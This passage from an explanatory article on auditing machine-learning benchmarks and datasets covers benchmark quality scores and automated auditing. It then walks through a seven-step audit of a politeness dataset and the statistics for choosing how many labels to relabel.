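| Implementation | A script reproduces the published results | 6.2 |

Implementation was the weakest stage. Seventeen of the 24 benchmarks had no easy-to-run script for reproducing their first published results, and four had a script that reproduced only some of those results. Fourteen reported neither repeated runs nor any measure of statistical uncertainty. MMLU had the lowest overall score, 5.5, while GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, scored 11.0.

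BetterBench's scores mostly measure how well a benchmark's makers documented and packaged it. BetterBench weights every criterion equally, covers only public benchmarks, and doesn't try to judge construct validity, which its researchers thought would need experts in each subject. A benchmark could therefore score well even if its answer key has errors. The BetterBench website accepts new benchmarks and corrections, so the scores can change.

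Later assessments found similar gaps. In their 2025 review, Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0% of benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) scored papers on five kinds of disclosure. Benchmarks for AI agents averaged 0.38 out of 1, compared with 0.66 for older kinds of benchmark. None of the agent papers fully specified the software needed to run the tests, mainly because they cited named versions that could later change instead of fixed copies identified by a hash. This was a small pilot, and according to the paper, these five kinds of disclosure may not be the right ones to score.

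In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks for unclear instructions, broken software and unfair grading. The agent reported a major problem in 25.7% of the tasks, with rates from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety and alignment. Some of these reports were false alarms, so 25.7% is not a measured error rate.

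### An audit in seven steps

An auditor could check the politeness researcher's dataset in the following order. The early steps are quick and mostly automatic, and a failure in one can make the later ones pointless. For example, relabelling is wasted work if the auditor has the wrong file.

1. *Trace each item to its parent.* A short script can look up the 1,700 corpus sentences by request number and check that the text matches. For the 200 sentences that a language model wrote, the auditor confirms that each parent exists and reads some of the pairs to see whether one sentence is a plausible rewording of the other.
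2. *Recompute the hashes and counts.* Removing 300 sentences from 2,000 should leave 1,700, and adding 200 should make 1,900. Checks this simple do find discrepancies. For example, Longpre, Singh and colleagues give the number of text datasets as 3,717 in one place and 3,713 in another. *SetGo* (2026) describes software that stores a hash for each file and the declared inputs and outputs of each processing step, so that an auditor can see where a mismatch began.
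3. *Rerun the filters.* The auditor applies the 20-word rule to the original 2,000 sentences and compares the resulting list with hers, because two different lists can have the same length. If they differ, the cause may be as small as whether a program counts "can't" as one word or two.
4. *Look for parents shared by the training and test sets.* He groups the items by their original corpus request and checks that no group appears in more than one set.
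5. *Relabel a random sample blind.* Reviewers judge the sentences in random order without seeing the old labels or knowing which sentences a model wrote.
6. *Train a classifier on surface cues alone.* He gives it features such as length and punctuation, but not the activations, and tests it on sentences whose parents it hasn't seen.
7. *Repeat the main result on data of a different origin.* For a politeness probe, this means requests that other people wrote and other raters labelled.

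The fourth step is easy to get wrong because the script has to trace each sentence's chain of parents back to the original request. In the researcher's file, the parent of sentence S-0017 is W-0412, and the parent of W-0412 is corpus request 1873. A script that compares only the parent column will not match the two sentences, although one is a rewording of the other.

A surface-cue classifier that can use every word in a sentence will learn words such as "thanks", which are part of being polite, so its success won't show that anything is wrong. The auditor should use only features that have nothing to do with politeness. Predicting politeness only from whether a person or a model wrote each sentence is about 56% accurate on this dataset. Guessing would often score anywhere from 45% to 55% on a test set of 380 sentences, so a single test could easily miss a cue of that size. Retraining with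 a different test set each time, until every sentence has been tested, narrows that range to roughly 48% to 52%. If the classifier still does well, the auditor has found a cue that the probe *could* use, and should test the probe on sentences where the cue predicts the wrong label.

The Stack Exchange half of the 2013 corpus is an obvious choice for the last step, but it is only partly independent. Different people wrote its requests, but the crowd workers labelled both halves under the same instructions. A probe that learned those workers' idea of an office email could therefore do well on both.

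The audit itself can also go wrong without anyone noticing. *Auditing the Audit* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) describes faults in the researchers' own audit of five safety benchmarks. One test changed the labels on the answer options to see whether models' scores stayed the same. However, the scoring program never read the changed labels, so for two of the benchmarks, every "changed" prompt was identical to the original and the scores would have looked perfectly stable. An earlier check had put the share of unchanged prompts at 0.2% and 1.8%, because it examined a different part of the code. While fixing the labelling fault, the researchers introduced another, which they noticed only when they inspected the models' probabilities after a rerun.

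This was one case study with two models, so it can't show how common such faults are. But an auditor can easily guard against them by planting known errors in a copy of the dataset, such as ten reversed labels and a pair split between the training and test sets, and confirming that the checks find them.

### How many items to relabel

If a share *e* of the labels is wrong, the chance of finding no errors in a random sample of *n* items is

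(1 − *e*)ⁿ

If the error rate *e* is 2% and the sample size *n* is 150, the chance of finding no errors is just under 5%. So if the reviewers find no errors in 150 random items, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 2%. In general, this limit is close to 3/*n*, often called the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

If the reviewers do find errors, the auditor needs a range. With *p* as the share of errors in the sample and *z* = 1.96, the Wilson interval, a standard 95% confidence interval for a proportion, is

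[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

| Items checked | Errors found | Estimated error rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 0% | Below about 2% |
| 300 | 0 | 0% | Below about 1% |
| 200 | 12 | 6% | 3.5% to 10.2% |
| 800 | 48 | 6% | 4.6% to 7.9% |

Finding 12 errors in 200 checked labels would mean that between 66 and 194 of the researcher's 1,900 labels are wrong. Checking four times as many labels only halves the width of that range, so 200 is a reasonable place to start.

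If a dataset has 1,700 sentences from a corpus and 200 written by a language model, a random sample of 200 would include only about 21 of the model's sentences, too few to estimate their error rate well. If the auditor suspects those sentences, they should draw a separate random sample from each source. They can then estimate the error rate for the whole dataset by weighting the corpus error rate by 1,700/1,900 and the model's by 200/1,900.

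The arithmetic assumes the reviewers are always right. Suppose 2% of the labels are wrong and the reviewers misjudge 4% of the sentences. They will disagree with about 12 labels in 200, and the auditor will report an error rate of 6%, three times the true one. The auditor should therefore have somebody else settle each disagreement before counting it as an error. Even experts often disagree. When Bean and colleagues had a second expert review 46 of their papers, average agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which for a yes/no question would mean giving the same answer about 76% of the time.

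#### Why a model's failures are a bad sample

Checking only the items a model got wrong overstates the label error rate, because label errors collect there. If 6% of the 1,900 labels are wrong (114 labels) and a model judges 90% of the sentences correctly, it will appear to fail on about 103 of the mislabelled sentences, where it gave the right answer, and on about 179 of the others, where it really was wrong. An auditor who reviewed only these failures would find wrong labels on 36% of them, six times the true rate.

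If *a* is the model's true accuracy, the share of label errors among its apparent failures on a yes/no task is

*ea* / [*ea* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *a*)]

With a model that is right 98% of the time, the share rises to 76% on the same dataset. Because the share depends on the model as much as on the data, it can't be used as the dataset's error rate. For the same reason, the share of faulty tasks that OpenAI found among o3's failures on SWE-bench Verified doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. Reviewing failures does give a minimum error rate, which is 5.4% for 103 known errors in 1,900 items.

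Checking only the items that an automatic auditor flags causes a similar problem. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues reviewed 56 of the major problems their agent reported in well-known benchmarks and fully confirmed 73% of them. With a sample this small, the true figure could be anywhere from about 60% to 83%. More importantly, the sample leaves out any faulty tasks that the agent missed. To estimate the overall error rate, they would also need to check a random sample of unflagged tasks.

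### What an audit cannot show

An outsider can look for gaps in a private dataset's record but can't check the data. If the owner published a hash in advance, an auditor who later gets access can confirm that the file hasn't changed since then. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes cryptographic proofs that could show which data a developer used in a training run without revealing the data. Neither method would show whether the labels are correct.

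Outside auditors may have less information than before. The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much developers disclose about their models. Its average score fell from 58 to 40 over its last two releases, according to the 2026 AI Index, as cited in *Frontier Lag* (2026). According to figures that Jewitt and colleagues cite, only 7.1% of the models on Hugging Face declare their training data in machine-readable form. Such records usually don't show whether a model trained on a test, and contamination tests based on the model's behaviour give only indirect evidence.

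If a company has retired the model that generated the data, the auditor can still relabel the sentences, look for duplicates and search for surface cues. But he can't check that the recorded prompt produces similar sentences, or find out how many batches the researcher threw away. Often he can't even identify the model. Longpre, Singh and colleagues found that 15.0% of synthetic text datasets named only "ChatGPT", with no version.

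Source pages disappear too. Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books from a pirate library, circulated under a permissive licence until a Danish rights group forced its withdrawal in 2023. When the source is gone, an auditor can compare a dataset with somebody's saved copy but has to trust that the copy is accurate. The politeness researcher's data is easier to check because Wikipedia keeps old versions of its pages, where the auditor could still find many of the requests. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* warns that a language model asked to guess the missing history may invent one. The auditor should record such gaps as "unknown" instead of filling them with a likely answer.

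### Who should do the auditing

The people who built a dataset are the obvious first auditors because they have the scripts and the rejected items, and they know why they made each change. An outsider reading only the final numbers could not have found the faults that Li and colleagues found in their own work. But builders want their dataset to pass, and they tend to share the assumptions that caused its faults. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues describe experts who leave out details that seem obvious to them when they write tasks. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a test of AI agents that work through typed commands, had fixed problems in 22 of its tasks, and the automatic auditor flagged 11 more tasks. The researchers checked seven of those 11 by hand and fully confirmed eight of the auditor's 11 findings about them. The auditor also missed a third of the problems that the maintainers had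 fixed, so neither could replace the other.

Peer reviewers can demand corrections before anyone relies on the data, so they have more influence than later critics. But they are unpaid and short of time, and few will relabel 200 sentences for a paper they may reject. It would be more realistic to ask them to rerun the authors' script, compare the hashes and counts, and check that the authors relabelled a random sample.

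Hosting sites could run some checks on every dataset. When somebody uploads a copy, a site could compare its hash with the original, show the parent's licence beside the new one, and ask the uploader whether the licence covers the data or only the code. That question alone might prevent many of the errors that the Data Provenance Initiative found. However, a site can't check whether a request labelled "polite" really is polite, and strict rules might drive contributors to a less demanding site. An automatic "verified" badge could also mislead users into thinking that the labels are correct.

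Independent evaluators have less reason than a dataset's creators to protect it, and they can apply the same standard to many datasets, as BetterBench does. The drawbacks are cost, limited access and delay, since a dataset may have thousands of users before anyone outside examines it. Evaluators will also concentrate on the most popular datasets, so a new set of 1,900 politeness sentences will probably never get a formal audit. Its author could instead swap datasets with another research group, and each group could relabel a random 200 items from the other's. At 30 seconds a sentence, that would take one reviewer less than two hours.
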